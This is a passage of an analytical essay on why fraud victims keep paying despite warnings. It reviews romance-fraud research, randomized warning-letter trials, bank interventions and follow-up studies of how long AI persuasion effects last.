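| Firm belief | 95% | 95 | Pays |
| Refusal to admit | 5% | 95 | May quietly stop paying |
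| Half-belief | 20% to 80%, depending on the day | 20 to 80 | Often pays, and avoids people who might check |
| Hope | 2% | 2 | Pays |
| Disbelief | 2% | 2 | Throws the letter away |

A firm believer gives the same rating as someone who refuses to admit the truth, although only the believer expects a cheque. The rating also doesn't distinguish people who are still hopeful, and will lose more money, from those who no longer believe. Adding a second slider for confidence, as Shen and colleagues did in their AI experiment, wouldn't necessarily help, because someone hiding doubts can exaggerate on that slider too. Later ratings could also mislead. If a firm believer's rating fell from 95 to 2 after a warning, the correction would look complete, but the person might still be hopeful and pay the next fee.

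Whether a victim chooses to check the claim can reveal more. A firm believer should expect a check to confirm the claim and has little reason to avoid an easy, decisive one. Mitchell offered Hanes such a check when he suggested going to Hong Kong to collect the money. Hanes instead wired $8 million that afternoon and did not fly out to meet the supposed partners for another six months. He may have been afraid of what he would find, or he may have believed the money was real but that there was no time to fetch it in person. To know which, someone would have had to ask him that day what he expected to find in Hong Kong.

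## Isolation and control in romance fraud

Hanes at least had a neighbour who warned him and suggested a way to check. Many romance fraud victims get fewer such chances, partly because offenders work to prevent them. Offenders fill the victim's time, move the conversation somewhere private, and give the victim reasons to avoid or distrust anyone who might object. Researchers have studied these tactics mainly by interviewing victims and reading their messages, and several researchers compare the tactics to domestic abuse.

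### Attachment before the first request

Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, interviewed 20 victims, all but one of them living in Britain, usually for three to five hours each. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000. The other four had lost no money but still felt like victims. Some came through the Serious Organised Crime Agency, then a British police body, and others had volunteered after answering an earlier survey. Whitty looked for themes that recurred across the interviews and arranged them into seven stages:

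1. The person hopes to find an ideal partner.
2. The offender presents a profile that seems to fit.
3. The offender grooms the victim through weeks or months of intimate messages.
4. The offender asks for money, starting with a small gift or a sudden emergency.
5. More requests follow, often with a new crisis each time.
6. In a few cases, the offender talks the victim into sexual acts on a webcam, and may later threaten to send out the recording.
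7. After learning the truth, the victim returns to the same fraud or enters a new one.

Most people who reached the last stage had skipped the sixth stage. The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of convenience, since Whitty's *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* divides the same crime into five.

The third stage does the most to make the victim dependent. Offenders made chatting a routine, often every morning and evening. One woman, Judy, received an email each morning and chatted for about two hours each night. She felt "completely addicted", and when a message was late she worried whether the man was all right. Victims also reread old messages, which they could not have done with phone calls. Most people who date online try to meet within weeks, but offenders claimed to live abroad, which explained why the couple never met.

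One man dropped a fraudster after two weeks, when the supposed partner asked for money from Nigeria. During the interview it emerged that a second fraudster was deceiving him. This fraudster had waited more than a year before asking for anything, and the man believed the relationship was genuine. But fraudsters don't always need long preparation. Another victim sent more than £90,000 over one weekend after about a month of contact.

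These interviews can show how victims remember being drawn in, but not how many people leave at each stage, because nearly everyone in the sample had become deeply involved. They also can't show that longer grooming causes larger losses.

### Keeping other people out

*Understanding Romance Fraud* (Cross, Dragiewicz and Richards, 2018) drew on interviews with 21 Australian victims who had each lost at least A$10,000. According to the researchers' summary in The Conversation, *The abuse tactics fraudsters use to break the hearts and wallets*, offenders quickly suggested moving from the dating site to private email or messaging. They presented the move as a sign that the relationship was becoming serious, but it also took the conversation away from sites that prohibit requests for money. Some offenders then tried to occupy the victim's attention all day. One watched for the light that showed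 when the victim was online and asked what the victim was doing there.

Offenders also encouraged secrecy, though victims sometimes wanted to hide the relationship themselves. One woman told the offender that her children would kill her if they knew what she was doing. He answered that a grown woman didn't have to do what her children said. Scamwatch, an Australian government service, says victims often fear that relatives will take control of their finances if they admit to a scam. A secret relationship is a warning sign, but the secrecy may have been the victim's idea.

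If relatives do find out, the offender can try to discredit them. *Distort, Extort, Deceive and Exploit* (Carter, 2021) examined one fraud through discourse analysis, a close study of how people use language to affect each other. The fraudster, "Avery", and the victim, "Mandy", exchanged WhatsApp messages for six months, and Mandy eventually lost £60,000. *Inside Romance Frauds*, Carter's shorter article on the same case, shows how Avery prepared Mandy for a request for money. He talked about the large sums that boxing promoters have to invest before they see a profit. Nine days later he said he needed £6,000 to clear goods at a port.

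Mandy sent the money, then told her family and friends. She wrote to Avery that they were horrified and that he would not get another penny. Two minutes later he replied that friends are jealous and would leave her lonely forever. Two days later he called himself the only man who loved her. If £6,000 was all she had sent by then, about 90% of her losses came after the warning. Mandy also had doubts of her own. When she agreed to send £50,000, which she said was everything she had, she told him she was taking a huge risk.

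Bank staff might also correct a victim's false beliefs, but DeLiema and colleagues note that fraudsters persuade victims to lie to staff about what a payment is for. Even staff who ask the right question may therefore get a plausible false answer.

A simple calculation shows why both secrecy and discrediting work. Suppose several people know about the relationship, and each has the same independent chance of convincing the victim that it is a fraud:

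Chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − chance for each person)^(number of people who know)

If five people know and each has a 30% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the victim tells only one of them, it falls to 30%. If all five know but the offender has made them look jealous, so that each has only a 5% chance, it falls to 23%. In this example, discrediting all five helps the offender slightly more than hiding the relationship from four of them. Friends and relatives talk to one another, so their chances aren't independent, and each extra person probably adds less than they do in this calculation.

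Friends can also be wrong. Ann, one of Whitty's interviewees, had a friend who was suspicious until the offender sent a huge box of flowers. The friend then decided that he must be genuine, and Ann began sending money. Offenders may also supply new friends. Many of the stories in Whitty's interviews included a diplomat, lawyer or doctor who backed up the supposed lover. Jane grew so close to one "diplomat" that she still missed his friendship when she was interviewed.

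### Going back after learning the truth

Most of Whitty's interviewees said a friend or relative had warned them and they had dismissed the warning. Police had more effect, at least for a time. Some women travelled to Ghana to collect money they believed was theirs, and armed men held them there for a couple of days. They came home still believing the story and kept paying until law enforcement told them it was a fraud.

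Yet most of the victims whom law enforcement told they were being defrauded later returned to the same fraud or entered a new one. Whitty gives no count, and because the sample came partly through a police agency, it may include an unusual number of serious cases. In some of the repeat frauds, a person claiming to be a West African police officer offered to recover the stolen money for a fee. In others, the offender admitted the fraud but claimed to have fallen in love with the victim during it.

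The relationship continues after that confession, and the victim no longer has to disbelieve the police to stay in it. Like the lottery victims who keep paying out of hope, the victim can fully accept the police's correction and still send money.

### How far the comparison with domestic abuse holds

Coercive control is a pattern of behaviour, such as isolation, monitoring and threats, by which one person dominates another, usually a partner. To compare romance fraud with this kind of abuse, Cross and colleagues searched their interviews with 21 victims for nine types of psychological abuse that psychologists had listed in the 1990s. Sixteen victims described abuse, and their accounts together included eight of the nine types, among them insults, periods of silence and isolation. The interviewers had not asked about psychological abuse directly, so the other five victims may have experienced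 it without mentioning it.

The Exeter interviews had no comparison group of people in genuine relationships, who also leave dating sites and message each other all day. Most of the interviewees were also speaking after they had learned the truth, which may have affected how they remembered the relationship. Kilden's *When romance becomes financial exploitation* (2026) describes Tove, a Norwegian woman who lost NOK 380,000 to a man she had met online. She called the experience psychological abuse and may have been right, but she too said this after discovering the fraud.

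Messages written at the time avoid that problem. Carter (2024), in *The Language of Romance Crimes*, analyses 71 extracts from 30 cases and finds similarities with coercive control in grooming, isolation, secrecy and self-blame. Carter chose the extracts to represent typical moments, and the cases involving sexual blackmail came from public sources that often left out the victim's replies. The extracts are good evidence that offenders use these tactics. To learn which messages changed what victims did, researchers would also need conversations in which the target broke off contact.

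The comparison helps explain why someone would obey while still having doubts, as Mandy did. It also highlights the fear of losing the relationship. Some offenders described in the Australian interviews disappeared for a week or two, leaving victims anxious about the relationship or the offender's safety. Pam, in Whitty's study, sent money after the offender had broken up with her and then come back. For a victim in this position, paying eases a fear that the offender has just heightened. The same fear could lead a person to return to an offender who has confessed.

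An offender's control over a victim explains less well why victims move on to a different offender, who has had no time to gain control over them. One man in Whitty's sample had fallen for romance fraud more than 40 times. Whitty compares some of these repeat victims to gamblers encouraged by a near win. Some of the men sent a small amount to each supposed partner and moved on quickly, hoping that the next one would be real. Heterogeneity, meaning prior differences between people, seems to explain their repeat victimization better than anything one offender did.

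Distance also limits how much a fraudster can control a victim. In *Experiences and Impacts of Intimate Partner Violence Against Men in Northern Ireland*, one man said his partner took his keys and told him he was not allowed out. Others had to account for their whereabouts all day, or had partners who used their children against them. A fraudster in another country can do little of this, and a victim can end contact by blocking an account. Aggression may even help the victim leave. Mark, one of Whitty's interviewees, left without paying after the messages turned hostile, and an Australian victim whose supposed partner became nasty began to think it wasn't love. Some offenders can still make serious threats from abroad, using webcam recordings.

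The two situations also differ in what the victim believes. Romance fraud victims are usually wrong about who their partner is, whereas many of the men in Northern Ireland came to put keeping the peace ahead of their own choices, which requires no such false belief. The comparison with abuse is therefore more useful for understanding behaviour and dependence than for explaining why a false belief lasts.

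All of this evidence comes from a narrow range of victims. Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues reviewed research from 2000 to 2021 in *What do we know about online romance fraud studies* and found that the studies of victims relied entirely on the Global North, apart from data from Malaysia. Whitty's model was also the dominant framework. Later studies that sort interviews into Whitty's stages support the model less than they would if the researchers had arrived at the stages independently.

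### Does isolation come before the fraud?

Carter objects to explanations that start from the victim's weaknesses and argues that a fraud needs only a determined offender and a person to contact. That argument can be true even if lonely people become victims more often, which surveys can test.

In their survey of 823 older people at addresses linked to mail fraud, DeLiema and colleagues asked how often respondents felt left out, felt isolated or lacked companionship. They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 3. Each extra point went with 46% more fraud incidents in the past year, after adjustment for income, age and other characteristics. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top therefore roughly doubles the expected number:

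1.46 × 1.46 ≈ 2.1

Respondents who lived with others reported about as many fraud incidents as those who lived alone, and frequent contact with friends and family had no statistically significant effect. Asking trusted people for financial advice did not seem to protect respondents either. In an analysis limited to the 639 people with complete answers, those who asked for advice more often also reported slightly more fraud. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that victims may not mention the offers to people close to them, or may hear about some frauds from those same people. Losing money may also lead people to ask for advice.

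Feeling alone may affect vulnerability to fraud differently from being alone. In a survey of 342 older Israelis, *Age Modifies the Interactive Effect of Loneliness and Social Support* (Weissberger, 2024) found that loneliness was less strongly linked to vulnerability to exploitation among people who felt well supported. Both surveys questioned people only once, so they can show that loneliness and fraud are linked but not which came first. Only about one in eight of DeLiema's respondents reported a romance scam or an impostor posing as a friend or relative, so the results may not apply to people who meet a fraudster on a dating site.

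A second analysis of mail fraud victims seems at first to show companionship declining as fraud continues. Langton and colleagues compared new victims with long-term victims, whose addresses also appeared in the old seized databases. They report that long-term victims were more likely to lack companionship frequently, and add that this could be either a cause or a result of the fraud. The detailed figures are less clear. These are the shares of people who answered the question:

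| Group | People who answered | Lack companionship "often" | "Often" or "some of the time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New victims | 50 | 24% | 54% |
| Repeat victims, recent payments only | 64 | 20% | 41% |
| Long-term victims | 390 | 22% | 60% |

New victims were slightly more likely than long-term victims to answer "often". Long-term victims reported more trouble only when the milder answer is also counted, and that gap would have closed if three new victims had answered differently. If continued fraud steadily reduced companionship, the middle group should fall between the other two, but it reported the least trouble. This survey is therefore weak evidence that long-term victims are more isolated, regardless of the direction of cause.

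Repeated measurements can help show whether isolation comes before or after exploitation. Han, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Interpersonal Dysfunction Predicts Subsequent Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Adults*, questioned 26 people at the start of a study and 13 more times over six months. Loneliness or dissatisfaction with relationships predicted later vulnerability to exploitation, though the sample was tiny and the study measured vulnerability rather than financial losses. There is also support for the opposite order. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* refers to research that treats financial exploitation as an early risk factor for social decline.

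A victim may be isolated before the fraud and become more isolated because of it. AARP's *Family Fights to Disentangle Father from Romance Scam, Part 2* describes Alfred, who had lost his wife and a daughter and drifted away from his wife's large family years before he began paying people he met online. In December 2021 his son Chris moved Alfred's last $100,000 to an account that Alfred couldn't reach. Alfred cut off contact and later sued him. Chris returned the money, which was gone within about a month, and Alfred died without speaking to him again. The fraud can't have caused Alfred's earlier isolation. It did lead to the break with his son, but through the family's attempt to stop the payments, and nothing in the story suggests that an offender told Alfred to cut him off.

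Researchers could test whether loneliness makes people more likely to pay fraudsters by randomly offering some people help with loneliness and then counting payments in both groups. Exposing people to real fraud to test whether it isolates them would be unethical, so researchers would have to follow a large group over time and see whose relationships change after they lose money to fraud.

### Signs of isolation that a study could record

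General questions about loneliness would miss much of what offenders do. A victim can see relatives every day and never mention the new partner. When Langton and colleagues asked people who had been sent a warning letter whether they had talked to anyone about the scam, 94 of 134 said no. More specific measures would cover what happens around the relationship, such as whether the victim tells anyone about it.

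| Sign | What to record | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who else knows | Each person who knows about the relationship or the payments, and how much they know | Friends may know only a cover story, and some "friends" may be characters the offender invented |
| Whom the person consults | The people they spoke to before their last few important decisions | Many people consult no one, with or without a fraudster |
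| Whether contact with others falls | Calls, visits and messages with people they already knew, measured several times | Illness, bereavement and genuine new relationships can also reduce contact |

The second measure has little room to fall, because only 8% of long-term mail fraud victims and 6% of new ones said they frequently took financial advice from people they trusted. It would be better to ask about all kinds of decisions, and about whose advice the person followed when people disagreed.

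For the third, researchers need a measurement from before the new relationship began. *Financial Exploitation Vulnerability and Social Isolation in Older Adults* (Gimm and Beach, 2020) used the Friendship Scale questionnaire with 528 older people and classed 12.5% as socially isolated. A single measurement like this can't distinguish people who were always isolated from those who recently lost touch with others. If contact falls, the study should also record who ended it and why, because a count of phone calls wouldn't distinguish Alfred's break with his son from one that a fraudster had demanded.

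## Warnings to people who are already paying

Tyson and Hanes went on paying after clear warnings, but a few cases can't show how common that is. People who stop paying at the first warning rarely make the news. To find out how often warnings work, researchers need a large group of known victims, a warning sent to a random subset of them, and a record of what all of them pay afterwards. Langton and colleagues' trial of warning letters had all three.

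### The postal letter trial

When American postal inspectors intercept a payment to a suspected fraudster, they hold it for three months and then usually send it back. The envelope arrives with a yellow "Return to Sender" sticker but no explanation. The trial tested whether an explanation would make people less likely to pay again.

The researchers randomly split 2,857 addresses into three nearly equal groups. The control group received only the returned payment. Households in another group also received a letter from the Postal Inspection Service explaining that it had stopped their payment to a criminal operation. The Service warned them that other fraudsters might now have their details, and told them not to answer any mailing that asked for money in return for a prize. The back of the letter showed a sample fraudulent letter with its tricks labelled.

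The third group received the same letter with a brochure, then four more mailings about two weeks apart. These included a newspaper with other victims' stories and a crossword, a brochure about the criminals behind the letters, and a thank-you card. The mailings invited people to become "Fraud Fighters" who help protect others. They did not call the reader a victim, because earlier research suggested that the word can threaten people's self-image and make a warning backfire.

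While designing the mailings, the team interviewed three former victims and two adult children of victims. One victim would have stopped paying sooner if they had known that the chance of a prize was zero, not just small. One would expect this from someone who pays out of hope.

From late March to late July 2023, the inspectors kept intercepting payments, and the researchers checked the return addresses against the three groups. The researchers dropped every address where any mailing had bounced, which left 2,253. About three-quarters of these belonged to long-term victims already known from the seized databases.

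| | Control | One letter | Repeated mailings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses analysed | 766 | 763 | 724 |
| Paid again | 219 (28.6%) | 200 (26.2%) | 170 (23.5%) |
| Long-term victims who paid again | 180 of 570 (31.6%) | 164 of 573 (28.6%) | 138 of 539 (25.6%) |

### Which differences exceed chance

Groups of this size would differ a little even if the mailings did nothing. A standard check is to divide the difference by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce. For the repeated mailings against the control group, in percentage points:

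z = (28.6 − 23.5) ÷ 2.3 ≈ 2.2

If the mailings had no effect, a gap this large in either direction would turn up about 2.5% of the time, which gives a p-value of 0.025. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as more than chance. The same calculation for the other comparisons gives these results:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated mailings and control | 5.1 | 0.7 to 9.6 | 0.025 |
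| One letter and control | 2.4 | −2.1 to 6.8 | 0.30 |
| Repeated mailings and one letter | 2.7 | −1.7 to 7.1 | 0.22 |
| Long-term victims: repeated mailings and control | 6.0 | 0.7 to 11.3 | 0.03 |
| Long-term victims: one letter and control | 3.0 | −2.4 to 8.3 | 0.28 |

Only the repeated mailings did better than the control group by more than chance would readily explain. *Calling all fraud fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the trial report, gives a similar p-value of 0.029. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the 0.017 that a strict correction for comparing three groups with one another would require. The figures for long-term victims add little independent support because those victims make up most of the sample.

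The data are consistent with the single letter having no effect or working about as well as the whole series. If the estimate for the series is right, the series kept about one household in 20 from paying again during the four months.

### What the trial could have missed

The team had planned for 10,000 addresses. Scam mail fell during the pandemic, and the Postal Inspection Service struggled to fill a post at New York's JFK Airport, where a contractor picked out suspicious envelopes. When the post became vacant again in the summer of 2023, the monitoring ended after four months instead of the planned six to twelve. The last of the repeated mailings had gone out in early May, so the team observed that group for only about two and a half months after the mailings stopped. The five-point gap therefore combines the effect of warnings that were still arriving with any effect that lasted after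 they stopped.

Inspectors could also intercept only payments sent to addresses they already suspected. A person who stopped answering letters but began paying a telephone fraudster would count as a success. The comparison would still be fair if hidden payments were equally common in all three groups, but a warning about the post might push some people towards other routes, which would make the mailings look more effective than they were. The researchers also had no postmark dates, so some payments from late March may have been in the post before the warning arrived, which would have the opposite effect.

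Published accounts of the trial disagree about the size of the effect. In their final report, Langton and colleagues describe a 17.9% fall in the rate of repeat victimization, which is the five-point gap as a share of the control group's rate:

(28.59 − 23.48) ÷ 28.59 = 17.9%

DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), in *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization*, give 22.4% instead, and Langton and DeLiema, in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, repeat it as 22%. The higher figure matches the fall in the raw number of households that paid again:

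(219 − 170) ÷ 219 = 22.4%

That may be where the higher figure came from. If so, it isn't adjusted for the repeated-mailings group being smaller by the end. Each extra mailing was another chance for an envelope to bounce back, and the team removed 228 of that group's addresses, compared with 186 control addresses. The groups started out equal in size, so the higher figure would be fair if nobody at the removed addresses paid again. Nobody knows whether that is true, so 17.9% is the safer number.

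The final report also gives conflicting figures for how many people remembered the letter. According to its text, about 60% of those who answered a later survey recalled it. In its table, 31% of the single-letter group and 36% of the repeated-mailings group answered yes, while 62% and 59% answered no. The figure in the text probably came from the "no" row by mistake. If only about a third of households remembered the letter a few months later, many of the people who paid again may never have read it or may have forgotten it.

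Few of those who remembered the letter reacted with hostility. Anger at the inspectors made up less than 5% of the reactions they reported, and worry that the letter was fake made up 4% in one group and 7% in the other. About 85% wanted another alert if the same thing happened again. Only a quarter of households returned the survey, though, and people who resented the warning may have been less willing to fill it in.

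### People who paid more than once

For chronic victims, the number of payments matters more than whether there was a payment at all. This is how often inspectors detected payments from the long-term victims during the four months:

| Payments detected | Control | One letter | Repeated mailings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 71.4% | 74.4% |
| One | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.7% |
| Two or more | 13.9% | 14.7% | 13.9% |

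The share of households that paid exactly once was six percentage points lower in the group that received repeated mailings than in the control group, but the share that paid at least twice was the same. Eleven control households paid six or more times, compared with 13 in each of the warned groups.

The trial included so few frequent payers that it could have missed a real fall of about four points among them. Langton and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the groups in how payments were distributed. But nothing in the pattern suggests that the mailings influenced the people who mattered most to the offenders. If the pattern holds in a larger trial, a campaign could reduce the number of victims by a fifth but barely affect the fraudsters' income.

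### Project Sunbird

An Australian scheme, Project Sunbird, seems at first to have done far better. Police in Western Australia searched financial records for people sending money to Nigeria, Ghana, Benin, Togo or Sierra Leone, and the state's Department of Commerce wrote to those who looked like fraud victims. Anyone who kept sending money received a second letter with more detail about the suspected fraud.

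Between March 2013 and July 2014 the department sent 1,969 first letters. According to The Conversation, about 66% of recipients stopped sending money and another 14% sent less. Among those who continued and received a second letter, 44% stopped and 33% cut back. If everyone who continued received a second letter, the share who had stopped by the end would be:

66% + (34% × 44%) ≈ 81%

Later figures were similar. WA ScamNet's *Project Sunbird* puts the share who stopped at 64% in 2014 and 72% in 2015.

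Sunbird had no control group, however, so these figures include everyone who would have stopped anyway. In the postal trial, 71% of the controls, who received no warning, made no detected payment in four months. Sunbird's method would have counted them as successes. The two groups of victims differ, and Sunbird's true effect may still have been large. But people who pay fraudsters often pause, run out of money or work out the truth for themselves. The police also selected people because they had recently sent money, so some decline was likely even without a letter.

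The observation period was also short. Officials compared the three months before the letter with the three months after. A victim who paid every four months could easily count as having stopped. In the four American mail frauds, the average gap between a first and second payment was 201 days.

Some people who seemed to stop paying may have only changed how they paid. Cross (2016), in *Fraudsters change tactics as a crackdown cuts some losses*, supports Sunbird but notes that the project tracked transfers to only five countries. Offenders had begun routing money through other countries, including some in Asia. Many victims in Cross's newer interviews had paid into Australian bank accounts, from which someone else moved the money abroad. Police had also heard of offenders asking for prepaid debit cards. None of these payments would have appeared in Sunbird's figures.

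A similar national scheme had the same weaknesses. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sent almost 1,500 letters in late 2014 and found that about 60% of recipients stopped sending money for at least six weeks. It acknowledged that some recipients might not have been victims, though almost three-quarters of those who contacted it after receiving a letter were.

There is better evidence that the letters helped particular people. Two recipients told police that they had been on the verge of suicide before the letter came. Others were much harder to convince. WA ScamNet reports that convincing victims often takes a lot of time, and describes a man who sent at least A$200,000 of other people's money to overseas criminals. In 2013 he gave a formal undertaking to stop taking money from others for this purpose, but he broke it and the state took him to the Supreme Court.

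### Banks and police

Unlike a letter, a bank can hold up the payment. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks, examined how well this works in romance fraud. Its *Combating romance fraud* (2025) covers six firms and 60 confirmed cases, with losses from £100 to £428,249. It can't provide a success rate because the sample was designed to include only people who had lost money, which left out customers whom a bank had stopped in time.

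In 42% of the cases, victims gave the bank a misleading explanation for a payment, often under the fraudster's influence. Some claimed to have met the person, and one produced forged documents. In 15% of cases the customer had already been a fraud victim while with the same bank.

But victims who keep paying after a bank steps in haven't always resisted a correction. In three cases, nobody at the bank tried to persuade the victim, who may have been persuadable. One customer told staff that a partner in the military could accept only cryptocurrency sent to Iraq. Staff saw screenshots of the conversations and approved the payment without challenge, and the bank failed to spot the fraud in four interventions. Another customer made 403 payments in a year, worth more than £72,000, or about £180 each, and the bank didn't notice the pattern. A third victim's father reported the fraud to a branch,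 which did nothing. That fraud lasted nearly 18 months and cost £121,000.

Where staff did try, patient, specific help sometimes worked. One employee sent a customer case studies of romance fraud and encouraged them to look for similarities with their own relationship. In a later call the customer confirmed that they had suspicions, and the bank prevented further losses. Other staff helped victims run image searches or check the fraudster's claims online. One firm called a victim 11 times over six weeks. The FCA chose these cases as examples of good practice, so we can't infer from them how often this kind of help works.

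Firms also limited daily transfers, stopped customers from adding new payees or blocked online banking. These restrictions can reduce payments without changing what the victim believes, and some victims got around them by paying from accounts elsewhere. A fall in payments through one bank is therefore poor evidence that a warning has changed the victim's mind.

Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, bank staff can alert the police when they suspect that a customer is being defrauded. Firms told the FCA that police visits don't always work when the customer is still under the fraudster's influence. In one case, the bank closed the account after repeated attempts to convince the victim had failed.

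### How long a warning lasts

Warnings can also fail because people forget them. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* with 1,976 American adults, most of whom had presumably never been chronic victims. One group watched a three-minute video on five common tricks of investment fraud, such as promises of enormous returns and false urgency. Another group read the same material as text, and a control group received neither. Everyone then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in several offers, without being told that some came from real frauds.

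Just after the lesson, the average rating for the fraudulent offers was 5.4 in the control group, 3.2 after the video and 3.0 after the text. Six months later, 90% of the participants answered again. The averages were now 5.8 for the control group, 5.7 for the video and 5.6 for the text, and the remaining differences were well within chance. Retention of the text's effect was roughly:

0.2 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 8%

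Half of the people who had received a lesson were randomly assigned a reminder after three months, in whichever format they hadn't seen. At six months they averaged 5.2, which was better than both the control group and the people who had received only one lesson, by more than chance would explain. But the gap from the control group was only about a quarter of what it had been at the start.

The reminder had no detectable effect on the third of participants with the lowest cognitive test scores. Those in this third who had only read the text did slightly worse than the control group at six months, because they thought the fraudulent offers were less likely to lose them money. People with low financial literacy also benefited little from the reminder. The investments were hypothetical, so these people lost nothing, but the results suggest that a campaign could help the average person without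 helping some of those who most need it.

In the trial reported in the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, the effect of some warnings faded within weeks. Older volunteers telephoned past victims of telemarketing fraud and warned them about a particular scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant rang with a mock offer to help them apply for a government grant for a $279 fee. A warning about the grant scam reduced acceptance after two weeks but not after four. A warning about a different scam still had an effect after four weeks, but it also made people more likely to accept with some scepticism, which could still lose them money in a real scam.

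General warnings to people who aren't known victims may do even less. In *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda (2024) studied a message that a Danish bank sent through its online banking system, mainly to customers over 40. They compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other customers and found no sign that the message reduced fraud. They counted only each victim's first case in the period, so the study can't show whether the message affected repeat payments.

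### Forgetting and resistance

The evidence is better for repeated correction than for a single message, but the trials don't show why. In the education trial, people who received a reminder had seen their last message three months before the final test, while the others had seen theirs six months before. The reminder may have worked because it repeated the lesson or because it was more recent. Including a group that received its only lesson at three months would have helped distinguish these explanations. The postal trial has the same problem, since the repeated mailings continued into May. Sunbird's second letters reached people who had ignored the first, and nearly half of them then stopped, but some would have stopped anyway.

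Rejecting a warning is also less common than paying again. Of the households that received the full series of mailings, 23.5% paid again, but some of those people may never have opened the envelopes and others may have forgotten the contents. A smaller number of victims, such as the customer whose bank closed the account, plainly understood a warning and rejected it. No study has measured how many victims do this. To find out, researchers would have to ask people, when the next request for money arrives, whether they remember the warning and believe it.

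## AI persuasion trials that measured people again later

The short fraud lessons that Burke and colleagues tested lost more than 90% of their effect within six months. Several teams have checked AI persuasion the same way, by recontacting people weeks or months after a single conversation. Their results range from almost complete fading to no detectable fading.

### The ten-month follow-up

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that tested whether AI can out-argue skilled people. The first three covered ten British policy proposals. Participants rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, and software matched them with a partner for a text chat without telling them whether the partner was a person or an AI. After the chat, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, they rated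 the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

The human persuaders included 132 ordinary survey workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people further than every group did, beating the debaters by 4.6 points and the ordinary workers by 8.2. Its advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

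In September 2026 the team asked everyone to rate the proposals again. From the first three experiments, 2,782 people (about 69% of the original participants) did so, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten).

| Effect compared with the control group | Immediately | At follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
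| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

Both columns of effects come from the people who returned, so the retention figures compare the same people at both times. The AI's remaining effect is small. Someone it had moved from 50 to 63 would, on average, be back at about 52 at the follow-up.

The data don't establish that AI persuasion lasts longer than human persuasion, though the retention column seems to show it. If the human persuaders' effect had faded at the AI's rate, about 1.1 points would have remained, which is well inside their confidence interval. Equal fading would have left the AI about 0.8 points ahead at follow-up, which is also within the interval for its measured lead of 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). The AI may have been ahead after ten months only because its initial effect was larger.

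The team preregistered the four experiments, publicly recording its plans before collecting data, but not the follow-up. For the follow-up, it reused the preregistered statistical models, replacing the immediate ratings with the later ones, which left less room to pick a favourable analysis. People who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, and the AI's lead remained after adjustments for who dropped out. These checks give weaker support to the 1.9-point effect because it depends on the control group.

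### A second request for money

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice, but this time nobody tried to persuade them. The effects of the AI and the canvassers were no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than people who had talked to a canvasser, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

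This is close to the test of state dependence that the mail fraud records could not provide. The experiment randomly assigned who met the stronger persuader, and everyone later received the same request. If being persuaded to give once made people much more likely to give again, the AI group should have stayed well ahead. The interval makes it unlikely that more than about a third of the AI's original 14.7-pence lead carried over. A smaller carry-over remains possible, because if the lead had faded as much as the policy attitudes did, about 2 pence would have been left, which the experiment could easily have missed.

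The donors also lacked much of what might keep a fraud victim paying. They gave a small amount to a real charity, with no prize to wait for and no earlier losses to recover, and no one wrote to them between measurements.

The attitude results can't fill this gap, because a lasting change in someone's ratings is a poor guide to what they will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type and found that their effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Packing a conversation with information changed attitudes most but had little effect on actions such as signing a petition.

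### How fast the effect fades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, had a shorter follow-up. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers recontacted participants in the first experiment a month later and found that 36% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained for one set of conversations and 42% for another.

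It is tempting to put these figures and the ten-month result on one curve. The simplest curve assumes that the effect loses the same share of its remaining size every month, as a radioactive substance does. Its half-life, the time it takes to halve, is then:

Half-life = months passed × ln 2 ÷ ln(immediate effect ÷ later effect)

= 10 × 0.693 ÷ ln(12.9 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 3.6 months

The share left after one month would be:

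(1.9 ÷ 12.9)^(1/10) ≈ 83%

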